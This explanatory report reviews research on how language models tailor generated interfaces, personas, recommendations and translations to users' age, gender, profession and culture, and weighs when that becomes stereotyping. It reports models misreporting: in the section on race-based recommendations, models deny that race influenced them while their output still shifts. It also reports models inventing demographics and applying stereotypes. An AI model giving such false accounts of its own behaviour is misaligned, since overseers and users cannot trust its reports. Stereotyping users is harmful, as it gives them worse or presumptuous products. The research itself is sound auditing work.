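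No single assumption about older users explains both results. Line count is a poor measure of quality, since a longer program may have more features or just be clumsier. The findings still show that a user's age can change parts of a program that the user is unlikely to check.

### A shop that suits its owner

The shops are more worrying than the personal sites, because a shop is for its customers. The colours, which a program extracted from all 400 shops, followed patterns similar to those on the personal sites. Purple was most common for young women and blue was more common for men, though green was spread more evenly.

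The products also depended on the owner. About half of GPT-4.1's shops included a structured list of sample products. Clothing appeared in 19 of the young men's shops and in at most four of any other group's. Bath products and clothing accessories appeared mostly in older women's shops. DeepSeek wrote too few of these lists to compare.

Robert is 71, but he might sell skateboards to teenagers. The request included nothing about his customers, so the model used information about him, which was the wrong person to consider. Even supporters of the group view have no reason to want this, because the relevant group is his customers. Robert's age might be a weak clue to who they are, but a sensible designer would ask him.

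Owners will replace the sample products with their own, but they may well keep the colours. Describing the customers in the request might reduce the owner's influence on the design. Entezami and Endres did not test this, but it would be easy to do.

### What 20 users noticed

In the second part of the study, 20 people from a large university spent up to an hour building a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts. They were 19 to 36 years old, and 14 were women. Ten of them first spent seven minutes sketching a plan on paper.

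Thirteen participants said that ChatGPT had personalised its answers. All their examples were about content, and nobody mentioned personalised design or code. One participant had often used ChatGPT to edit a CV, and it filled in her professional skills so well that she did not change them.

Seven of the ten people without a plan kept the first layout ChatGPT gave them, usually a single scrolling page. Six of the ten with a plan built sites with several pages. Most participants chose their own colours, but three, all without a plan, did not mention colour and kept the blue and white ChatGPT gave them.

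Entezami and Endres conclude that people find it harder to recognise personalisation in design than in content. This is plausible, because participants saw only their own sites and could not compare them with what ChatGPT would have made for someone else. But the designs may not have been personalised. The researchers did not generate the same sites with memory turned off, and a blue and white scrolling page is close to what the models often produced in the first part. There is better support for their finding that people without a plan tend to accept what they get, so if a model bases a design on a stereotype, many users will leave it in place.

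Fourteen participants had saved memories and read them during the interview. They found the memories mostly accurate, though some were out of date or came from a single conversation. One participant was alarmed that ChatGPT had stored his date of birth, the kind of cue that changed the websites in the first part. Some participants were happy for ChatGPT to remember a software project but did not want it to carry personal details into unrelated chats.

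### Profession and the workers models invent

Entezami and Endres varied only age and gender. The evidence on profession comes mainly from research on personas, which some design teams now ask models to write. In *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), Salminen, Amin and Jansen analysed 83 prompts from 27 research articles that used language models to create or evaluate personas. They say nearly all the personas included demographic details, although they counted only 21 articles (78%) with prompts that asked for them.

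These details made up 78 of the 150 attributes in the prompts. Age appeared 16 times, and occupation and gender 11 times each. Goals and needs appeared only twice each, and digital literacy once, though all three are much more useful to a designer than a person's gender. Not all the articles were about interfaces, so the balance may be better in design work.

When a prompt asks for a worker's gender and ethnicity without supplying any data, the model has to make them up. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report generating more than 1.5 million personas for 41 American occupations with GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. They compared these personas with US labour statistics for 2023.

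The models usually assigned one gender to each job. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave all workers the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender, and Gemini 89%. The researchers also measured the gender balance of each occupation as entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between men and women. Real occupations averaged 0.66 bits, equivalent to a split of about 83 to 17, while Mistral's averaged 0.15 bits, or about 98 to 2.

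The errors for race were larger on average. Across all occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. Because Black workers make up a much smaller share of the workforce than White workers, the 9-point shortfall left them almost entirely absent from many jobs. In all four models, the share of housekeepers who were Hispanic was about 48 points too high, and Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

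The models often exaggerate real majorities, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the personas had the gender that is in the minority in real life. In 20 of these, the model made women the majority in a mostly male job. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models generated mostly female chefs. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, when the real figure is 20%. Van der Linden and colleagues think companies' efforts to make outputs more diverse may have overcorrected.

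*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports a similar result in stories by ten models. Women were typically 65% to more than 80% of the characters, but stereotypes about which jobs they do remained. The models still ranked occupations from most female to most male in much the same order as people do.

These audits measure only how models describe workers, but those descriptions could affect the screens that models build for them. A team might ask a model to describe a typical housekeeper or developer, then ask for a screen that suits this person. The second request would include a gender that the model had made up, and the website experiment suggests that this could change the screen's colours. No study here tested the two steps together.

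Socioeconomic status, which is broader than profession, may also affect a model's answers. According to *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), describing the user had little effect on answers overall, but high-status profiles got answers that were more positive in tone (d = 0.48) and somewhat more helpful (d = 0.26) than low-status profiles did.

### Do newer models make fewer assumptions?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the website experiment with late-2026 models. Related research suggests that newer models still make assumptions about users, but it covers text or ordinary code.

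In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, usually a job and one or two hobbies. The models then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the facts supported each claim about the person, and agreed with a human checker on 90% of a sample. On average, 10.5% of the claims were stereotypes and 31.1% had no basis.

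Describing the person's home was the task most like designing a screen, because the model had to guess at visual taste. In that task, 20% of the claims were stereotypes and 38% had no basis. For example, models assumed that a software engineer would have a modern, functional flat. Models did better on gifts, where they could use the hobbies they had been given.

Newer models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but they did not stereotype less. Stereotypes made up 7.1% of claims from GPT-4o-mini (a small model from 2024), 9.4% from GPT-5.5 and 11.3% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. More specific facts about a person seemed to reduce unsupported claims. These made up 37% of claims about people who went against a stereotype, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, compared with 45% for people who fitted one.

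Asking a model what it assumes about a user is a poor way to find out what it will assume during a task. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from a user's age, gender and profession, the judge rejected fewer than 5% of their answers, but the same models made far more unsupported claims while doing the tasks. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models roughly matched people's views of which roles are male or female when asked directly, but they invented too many men when writing film and television material in local languages.

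*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the website experiment. The researchers gave two models 1,055 programming puzzles, either with no description of the user or with one of 18 descriptions that combined a nationality, a gender and either one or seven years' experience as a developer. None of these details was relevant to the puzzles. The researchers chose the wording that made a model mention the user's background most, so the effects would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

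Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the puzzles without a description and an average of 66.0% with one. Only one of the 18 drops was too large to be explained by chance. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 36.7% to 41.2% with a description, but it also left fewer puzzles unfinished (about 203, down from 275). The percentages appear to count unfinished puzzles as failures, which would explain much of the improvement.

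Gemini's code was also harder to maintain when the prompt described the user, especially as a junior developer. Its score on a standard index fell from 75.6 without a description to as low as 65.8 with one. Part of the drop may come from extra comments in Spanish or Portuguese, which make the code longer. GPT-OSS-120B received the same irrelevant information and showed no such effect. The two models also responded differently in the website test, so a provider cannot assume that a test of one model applies to another.

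### A typical guess or a stereotype?

The sameness of these outputs is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems. *Alignment by Stereotyping* gave models the age, education, occupation and other details of 1,000 real people and asked the models to predict each person's answers to 55 survey questions about values. For 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the typical answers of their group than the person's own answers were. When people were compared with other members of their group instead, the figure was about 50%.

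A model that knows only someone's group often can't do better than guess the group's typical answer. If it did this perfectly, it would score close to 100% on the same measure. If most older American men did woodworking, for example, listing it for all of them would be the best available guess. The guess becomes harmful when the typical answer is wrong, or when the system treats it as a fact about the user.

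The audit of occupations shows, by comparison with labour statistics, that the typical answer can be wrong. The website study has no such benchmark, because Entezami and Endres did not compare the skills with data on people's real hobbies. They also did not generate any sites for a user without a name or age, so their results cannot show whether purple for young women or blue for men was the departure from the model's usual design. The study covered only two traits, used only common American names, and included nobody between 26 and 65.

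Providers may find it difficult to keep a model's useful guesses about users and remove the rest. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that respond to speech, reports that models that were better at adapting to a speaker's gender on request also stereotyped more when not asked to adapt. The models did not reliably distinguish the two situations.

The biggest gap is that nobody asked the groups which websites they liked. Older women might prefer green, or they might prefer the dark blue that GPT-4.1 almost never gave them. Even if they like green, choosing it for them because of their age might still be wrong (see "When adapting to a group becomes stereotyping"). A blind comparison, which the research on cultures also lacks, would show which sites each group prefers. For the shop sites, customers should do the comparing.

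## What models assume about a user's culture

All the imaginary users in the website experiment had common American names, so the experiment cannot show what the models would have built for someone called Mei or Mohammed. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the screens that models generate for users from different countries or ethnic groups. The closest work is *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), which examines six tools that use a model to build a website from a description, and looks for the stages at which designs may start to look alike. It does not focus on how the sites change with the user.

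The evidence on culture comes almost entirely from text, such as recommendations, survey answers and translated emails. This evidence matters for interfaces because the same model writes both the text and the code from the same input. A model that treats a user as Asian when it recommends a film could do the same when it chooses a colour scheme. But the effect may be weaker in a layout, or absent.

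### Cues to culture and ethnicity

Few people state their ethnicity in a request, but a model can infer it from the language or dialect of the message, a favourite dish or the name of a club. Stored memory can carry these cues into later conversations, so a recipe someone asked about in March could affect a web page they request in June.

Names are especially hard to keep out of a model's input. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways they get there: the chatbot asks for one, a document such as a CV contains one, or the system has stored one in memory. When prompts included names, the models made significant assumptions about users' cultural identity for several cultures. Such assumptions can easily be wrong, since a user named Hiroshi Tanaka may be a Brazilian whose family has spoken Portuguese for three generations.

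The language of a message is good evidence of what the user can read, but weaker evidence of their culture. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that countries with quite different values share Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Many people also write in English at work without wanting to sound American. A study's results can also depend on which cue it uses to indicate a user's persona. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues) showed this with six kinds of cue (see "How to test a personalised interface with the people it is for").

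### Reading the guess inside the model

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied what models infer about users in 14,000 conversations built from templates. In each one, a simulated user introduced themselves and then sent six messages asking for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status in the introduction, and others stated none of these. The items in the messages were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup with Asian people.

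The researchers used small open versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, because they needed access to the models' internal calculations. As a model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from those numbers, in this case the user's group. To train it, the researchers followed each introduction with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the numbers at that point. The probe gives each group g a score:

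score(g) = w(g) · h

Here, h is the model's list of numbers, and w(g) is the list of weights the probe learned for group g. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The probe predicts whichever option scores highest, either a group or "no information". It learned to identify the stated group perfectly from the introductions.

When users mentioned stereotypically Asian things without stating their race, the probe classified them as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. In Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. These effects are strong, but the users mentioned stereotypes of the same group in all six messages, which real people would rarely do. The probes also had faults in neutral conversations, where Gemma's predictions became more random over time and both models' predictions drifted towards classifying users as children.

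A probe shows that a model's internal state contains a guess, but not that the guess affects the output, so the researchers also asked the models questions. When asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect questions revealed more for some groups. After a conversation full of Asian stereotypes, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

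Stating an identity helped, but stereotyped cues sometimes outweighed it. In Gemma, this happened whenever users said they were White but mentioned another group's stereotypes, and whenever the stereotypes were about Asian or Hispanic people. The probe chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of these conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. The other two models made this mistake mainly with gender.

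Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected these errors by steering, which means changing the model's internal numbers while it writes. They added a multiple N of the probe's weights for the stated group:

new h = h + N × w(g)

Steering raises the group's score by N × (w(g) · w(g)), which is positive whenever N is positive. At the end of conversations with conflicting stereotypes, the steered models rated the stated group as most likely at least 77% of the time, and for many groups every time. N needs careful tuning because, if it is too large, the answer contains only the group's name.

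Steering worked much less well for users who had not stated an identity. When the researchers steered towards "no information", the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. The method can therefore help a model use the identity a user has stated, but it cannot yet help the model avoid assuming one. It also requires access to the model's internals, so a company using a closed model would need the provider's help to apply it.

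### Recommendations that follow race

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested seven larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on decisions with more serious consequences. They sent about 120,000 requests to recommend universities in the United States or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests gave no clue to the user's race. Others stated it, mentioned something associated with a racial group, or used dialect features.

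For each recommended place, the researchers used official statistics to find the percentage of people there who shared the user's race. Stating a race raised this percentage most, except for White users. Details associated with a race, such as an organisation the user volunteered with, had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect had little or no effect.

The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. These are the average percentages for GPT-4o's neighbourhoods:

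| User's race | No clue to race | Clue given, model denied influence | Clue given, model acknowledged influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10.6 | 11.9 | 18.5 |
| Black | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Hispanic | 35.2 | 38.3 | 49.0 |
| White | 39.2 | 39.3 | No cases |

When Black, Hispanic or Asian users had stated their race, the models usually acknowledged that it influenced their recommendations, but they did so in at most 7.7% of cases when the clue to race was indirect. In many of the cases where they denied the influence, their recommendations still shifted. The shift was only a few percentage points and not quite universal. Kantharuban and colleagues report significant bias in every model, but for GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users, the figure was almost the same when the model denied the influence (11.18%) as when it had no clue to the user's race (11.17%).

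A model can falsely deny that a user's background shaped a page without deliberately concealing anything, because it writes the denial from the text of the conversation, which contains no record of what affected the page. Users therefore cannot rely on asking the model whether their background had an effect. Comparing the page with one made without the cue about their background is a better check.

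The models also described neighbourhoods differently to users who had the same transport needs and differed only in dialect. They emphasised subways and buses to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and car access to Asian users. A generated page about moving house could easily give these users different maps or filters, and they would not see which options other people got.

Even when users left race out of their requests, the recommendations suited White users best, as measured by how many people in the recommended places shared the user's race. White users got much the same places whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get places where more people shared it. However, the researchers didn't ask anyone whether they wanted to live near people of their own race, and someone who mentions being Black may just want to avoid places where they would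 be unwelcome.

Even people who do want such recommendations may get a narrow choice. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's contained more than half.

### Generated personas and people's own words

A design team may ask a model to describe a typical user from an ethnic group before asking it to design a screen. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such descriptions with what people write about themselves. They asked 126 Americans six questions on topics such as their average day, skills and values. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas matched to these participants. Each model did this four times per participant, with information ranging from race alone to a profile that included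 age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

The researchers looked for words that distinguished each group from White people. In the models' Hispanic personas, these included "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz". American Indian personas had "ancestor", "elders" and "wisdom", and Asian ones had "immigrant" and "kimchi". The human participants mostly wrote about work, family and daily life. Their distinctive words included "technical", "science" and "god" for Hispanic participants, and "math", "anime" and "games" for Asian ones. The groups differed somewhat, and "math" fits a stereotype, but the models did not produce most of these differences.

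The personas were also too similar within each group. When the models had only a persona's race to work from, their texts scored 1.68 on a measure of variety for White personas, but 1.11 for Asian and 1.10 for American Indian personas. People's own texts scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in all five main groups. A team that generated ten Asian personas to represent a range of users would therefore get less variety than it expected.

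These stereotypes are easy to miss because they are flattering. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' Hispanic personas scored 0.81 for positive language, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic people's own answers. Reviewers who look only for insults would probably approve a persona who is resilient, vibrant and proud of her heritage, although they would learn little about what she needs from a banking app.

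The comparison somewhat exaggerates the models' focus on race. Their prompts began with phrases such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", while the survey's introduction didn't draw attention to race when it asked people to describe themselves. People might have written more about their heritage if the question had begun with it. But race still dominated the models' responses when the prompt included a job and a relationship, which would normally give them plenty else to write about. The human samples were also small, with 21 to 28 people in each of the main groups.

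### Asking a model to answer as someone from another country

A user or provider can also tell the model which culture to follow. Tao and colleagues tested this with ten questions from international surveys of values, such as whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer first as an average human being and then, for each of 107 countries and territories, as someone born and living there.

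The answers place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. If the model's answers are at (x₁, y₁) and the real survey answers at (x₂, y₂), the mismatch is the distance between them:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

When the prompt didn't name a country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan's, at 4.10. Naming the country reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. Depending on the model, the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries and stayed the same or got worse for the rest.

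The instruction worked very well for Jordan, where the distance fell to 0.36. But the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. GPT-4o was thus much closer to real Finns when it answered as an average human being than when it answered as a Finn. The distance also rose for Taiwan, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default had not suited Taiwan well to begin with. On this test, adding the user's country to every request would have improved the match for most countries but worsened it for some, and a provider could only find out which by checking each one.

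These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The test also measured abstract values, and a system would need further rules to turn those into a design, like the Hofstede-based rules that failed in Rwanda. It would need them even if it used the scores only as hints about style, as *Don't Box Me In* (2026) does for conversation.

Changing the language of the questions does not seem to solve the problem. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with survey data. The judgements varied by language but did not reproduce the differences between countries. They were closest to the survey data from Western, industrialised countries.

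Sometimes a model has the right information about a culture but applies it too rigidly. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test of cultural knowledge. When asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model may answer only "chopsticks", although the correct answer also includes spoons. A generated recipe page could make the same mistake by showing only chopsticks beside a bowl of soup.

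### Writing for a Japanese reader

Instructions about culture may work better when the task has clear conventions. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from American employees to their supervisors into Japanese. The emails included a request for more time, an apology and a refusal to attend an event. Each was translated with three prompts. The first was just a request for a translation. The second gave the model the role of a translator who knew Japanese business etiquette, the context that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and an instruction to use a polite tone. The third added detailed rules, such as using the supervisor's job title.

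With the first prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a respectful suffix, which is still too familiar for a Japanese office. With the second, it switched to surnames, and with the third it also used job titles. The longer prompts also produced more apologetic and deferential phrases. The researchers had expected these prompts to make the emails less direct, but they did not do so consistently.

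Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7. They scored the plain translations 5.52 for appropriateness, those with the second prompt 5.72 and those with the detailed rules 5.83. Both improvements over the plain version were statistically significant, but the difference between the second and third prompts was not. Willingness to do what the email asked rose from 5.41 to 5.55 and 5.64, and only the detailed rules clearly improved on the plain version.

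Tenzer and colleagues conclude that a single line about the audience can noticeably improve a translation. Their result only partly supports this, because their second prompt also gave the model a role and asked for politeness, which might have helped without any mention of Japan. The gains were also small, since people already found the plain translations fairly appropriate.

The researchers suggest that software should offer cultural profiles that users can see and choose, such as "Japanese workplace" or "U.S. workplace". They did not test such profiles, but letting users choose has a clear advantage over inferring culture from a name. In these emails, the relevant culture was the recipient's, and the sender knew who the recipient was. The same would be true if an American employee shared a generated page with colleagues in Osaka.

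### A Korean persona and an answer in Korean

Developers often ask a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language, because this is easier than working in that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested whether the two approaches give the same results. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 600 questions about friends, family, relationships and work from an English-language advice forum. They answered in two ways for each of 12 languages. For Korean, for example, a model answered the English question in English as a native Korean speaker, and also answered a Korean version of the question in Korean. The researchers had the Korean answers translated into English.

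The personas' advice sounded warmer and more positive, but it was less concrete and gave less attention to the other person's feelings and less help with planning what to do. When a user complained that her boyfriend always answered criticism with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5's Korean persona wrote a reply demanding that he take responsibility, while the answer written in Korean explained that the criticism was meant to improve the relationship.

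The models also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach. They chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases when answering ordinary English questions, 32.3% when answering as a persona and 28.8% when answering in the other language. The persona therefore reduced confrontation by only about a third as much as the change of language did.

Translation could explain some of the difference, but the main results held when the researchers kept only the best-translated questions. They also held with different wordings of the persona prompt. No native speakers judged the advice, so the study cannot show which version is better. Answers written in Korean may still reflect American assumptions, especially since the questions came from an English-language forum.

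A company might check its Korean interface by asking in English for a screen that suits a Korean user, then release the product to people who write their requests in Korean. The two requests could produce different screens, so the company should test the requests its users will make and have those users judge the results.

### What a country label can settle

A country label is most useful for conventions that depend on place and leave little room for taste. For example, 03/04 means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. The label can also help a model choose the right currency, address format and emergency number without assuming anything about the user's values. It is less reliable for language, because Switzerland has four national languages and many people in the United States would rather read Spanish than English.

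The model also needs to use the right country, which is normally where people will use the page and may not be where the user's family came from. A Korean living in London who wants a page for dental appointments needs British phone number and date formats, perhaps with Korean text. Names and favourite foods are at best clues to ancestry. A model that correctly inferred from them that the user was Korean, and then switched to Korean phone number formats, would make the page worse.

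A user's country can help a model choose colours, density and tone for a first version, but the model cannot tell from it what that particular user likes. Plum and colleagues point out that culture affects individuals differently and crosses national borders. Someone who grew up in Seoul may want a full, colourful page for shopping and a plain one for work, and a model could not tell from their passport or surname which they wanted today.

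## When adapting to a group becomes stereotyping

A system can predict a group's tastes well and still treat its members unfairly, so fairness has to be tested separately. People who argue about personalisation use at least five tests: whether the generalisation is true, whether anyone gets a worse product, whether the trait matters for the task, whether the user agreed, and whether the system treats the user as an individual.

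Three cases show how these tests differ. In each, the system knows the user's age or gender and little else. A man of 70 asks for a page explaining his pension and gets large text. A woman asks for a personal website and gets a pink one. An older man who owns a hardware shop asks for an online shop, and the system leaves out the sales reports and discount codes that a younger owner would get, because it associates age with difficulty using software. The shop case is hypothetical, and in the website experiment DeepSeek actually wrote more code for older shop owners than for younger ones.

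### Is the generalisation true?

Of the adaptations considered here, larger text for older users rests on the most accurate generalization. Near vision declines with age, so a 70-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to struggle with small type, although many people that age read ordinary type comfortably with glasses.

The other two generalisations have much less support. Reinecke and Gajos found that women liked colour slightly more than men did, but that isn't evidence that women prefer pink. They also found that people over 50 did not prefer simpler pages, so their results give no reason to simplify a program for older users. An older man who wants an online shop has probably also used more software than most people his age.

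The philosopher Lawrence Blum warns in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (2004) that a trait can be more common in one group than in another without most of the group having it. Suppose that 10% of women and 2% of men want a pink website. "Women like pink" is then true as a comparison, since women are five times as likely to want one, but a system that gave every woman a pink website would be wrong for nine in ten of them.

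Even a generalisation that holds for most of a group can lead to unfair treatment. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, discusses a 1965 protest at Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter where managers had told the staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff took this to mean anyone who looked gay. Beeghly argues that the protesters would have had the same complaint even if young gay customers had been rowdier on average, because they wanted the staff to judge each person by how they behaved.

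Blum offers a better way to use an accurate generalisation. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He thinks a teacher may watch a particular Latino student more closely for signs of struggling, but should not treat that student as likely to drop out. A system could use age the same way, by putting a text-size button at the top of the pension page or checking the setting on the man's phone before enlarging anything.

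### Does anyone get a worse product?

The shop program fails the test of equal quality because the older owner made the same request as a younger one but can do less with the result. The pension page passes because the man still gets all the information, though he has to scroll a little more. The pink website also passes if people can read it and its buttons work.

The worse product is harder to identify when the simpler one may suit some people better. A beginner might get more done with five buttons than with fifty. A reasonable version of the test is whether both owners can do the same things with similar effort. A program that opens on a simple screen and keeps the sales reports behind a button would pass.

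Turner and Turner (2011), in *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?*, give the example of early word processors, whose designers assumed that the secretaries using them, who were women, would always be novices. Such a program has little to offer a secretary who becomes an expert.

Equal quality is the easiest of the five tests to check from outside, because an auditor can compare what two users receive. But a page can pass this test and still be insulting. A woman may resent being given a pink page even if it works as well as the blue one given to a man.

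### Does the trait matter, and whose trait is it?

A trait is relevant if it matters for the task and belongs to the person who will use the page. Age is relevant for the man with the pension because it is a stand-in for eyesight, which affects reading, and he will read the page himself. If he had asked for a page about his granddaughter's football team, his eyesight would be a poor reason to enlarge the text for the other families.

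The woman's gender has no bearing on how a personal website works, and its readers will mostly be her visitors. If she wants the site to express something about her, including her femininity, she can say so.

Customers use the shop front, so the owner's age is irrelevant there. He will use the screens for adding stock and checking orders himself, so his experience with software matters for those. But age is a weak guide to experience, and the system could ask him how much he has.

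The stronger the link this test requires, the more it rules out. A strict version would let the system use only the need itself, such as poor eyesight, and never age, while a loose version would allow any statistical link, including the one between women and pink in the example above. How strong the link should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with the choice of a default text size.

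### Did the user agree, and can they see it?

None of the three users asked for the change, and some can see more of it than others. The man will notice the large text and can shrink it. The woman can see that her page is pink, but not that a man would have got a blue one. The shop owner cannot see the missing features. Users cannot reliably find out by asking the model, because when a user's race has affected its recommendations, the answer is often that it has not.

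A better disclosure would be a short note on the page that explains the change, based on a record of what the system used, with a button to undo it. Many people would find "Larger text, because your profile says you are 70" considerate. Few companies would want to print "Pink, because you are a woman", which is a good sign that they should not make that change.

There is little recent evidence on what users accept. Entezami and Endres interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who disagreed about whether personalisation helped. They generally liked it when it saved effort or added information that suited the task, and disliked it when ChatGPT kept returning to something irrelevant from an earlier chat. One woman found it useful for structuring her website but not for writing that sounded like her. Another, who objected to ChatGPT remembering personal details, said, "I want it to feel like a machine."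 A third was happy for the company to collect her information as long as doing so improved the results.

Fifteen of the 20 people knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one chat to another, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory and Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation out of memory. Someone who has never heard of these controls has not meaningfully agreed to what they allow. After reading his stored memories, one man said he would use temporary chats or turn memory off for some tasks.

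These interviews suggest that people judge personalisation by whether the information fits the task, which is close to the relevance test. But no participant was over 36, so we can't tell from the interviews how a man of 70 would feel about large text. The participants also talked mainly about content and memory, and agreeing to let a system remember your age is different from agreeing to be given a simpler program because of your age.

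### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, including their preferences and interests. Choosing a layout from a known user's stored age or gender probably fits this definition. The GDPR allows profiling but requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and to tell people how it uses their data. People can object when the company relies on a legitimate interest. Stricter rules cover fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit, but choosing a font size is very unlikely to qualify. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about health or ethnic origin, but not to age or gender as such.

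Equality law is closer to the test of equal quality, because a claim generally depends on whether someone was treated less favourably. The woman would struggle to show that pink is less favourable than blue. EU directives ban discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in the supply of goods and services, but not by age. National laws can go further, as in Britain, where the Equality Act 2010 bans service providers from discriminating against adults by age unless they can justify it. The shop owner would therefore have a stronger case in Britain than under EU law alone.

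The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposal would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty new obligations. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that the proposal covers practices and technologies including manipulative design, personalised pricing and AI agents, but leaves too much responsibility with users. Disclosure has the same weakness in the shop case, because a notice protects the owner only if he reads it and works out what he is missing.

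### Treating people as individuals

People who object to being stereotyped often mean that nobody has looked at them as individuals. Blum thinks all stereotyping has this fault, even when the stereotype is flattering, because the image of the group keeps people from seeing the person and the variety within the group. He defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold on to despite evidence against them.

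On Blum's account, a person can stereotype without believing the generalisation. For example, someone may clutch their bag when a Black man walks past without ever having thought that Black men are dangerous. This account is easier to apply to AI models because we don't have to settle whether they have beliefs. The gap between the person's beliefs and behaviour also resembles the one Sun and colleagues found between models' direct answers about a user and their assumptions during tasks.

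The usual reply is that every judgement about people relies on generalisations. Beeghly quotes the philosopher Michael Levin, who wrote that people "are and must always be judged by the classes to which they belong". Beeghly rejects the idea that judging by group is always wrong, and gives the example of a five-year-old who loses her mother in a supermarket, sees a stranger in what looks like a staff uniform and expects help. The child is judging the stranger by group membership and may be mistaken, but she does nothing wrong.

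Turner and Turner similarly conclude that stereotyping is "almost inevitable" when designers picture their users, because it saves so much mental effort, and that the evidence for proposed remedies is "patchy at best". A varied team may not prevent stereotyping. They describe an all-female research team at Deutsche Telekom that chose fabric and fur, but not steel, as creative materials for women in a study of mobile phones.

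They also saw stereotyping in their own students. When 42 male students had to design an iPhone app for women, almost all of them imagined busy, successful and attractive women in their mid-twenties. A year later, 51 students could choose their own users, and 78.4% of the people they imagined were male. A market report found that 75% of British iPhone users were men, so the stereotype was roughly right. But the students may just have imagined people like themselves, who happened to resemble iPhone users at the time. That habit would mislead them if they were designing for people unlike themselves, such as hearing aid users.

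This reply shows that designers have to start from generalisations, but it is a weaker defence of a system that builds a page for one person, because the system can ask that person what they prefer.

Two philosophers have therefore proposed versions of the individual test that allow generalisations about groups. According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whose view Beeghly discusses, we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues that people matter as individuals because they can shape their own lives. Respecting this means giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices they have made, and leaving room in our predictions for them to choose differently. He compares ignoring those choices to judging a work of art without considering what the artist did with the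 materials.

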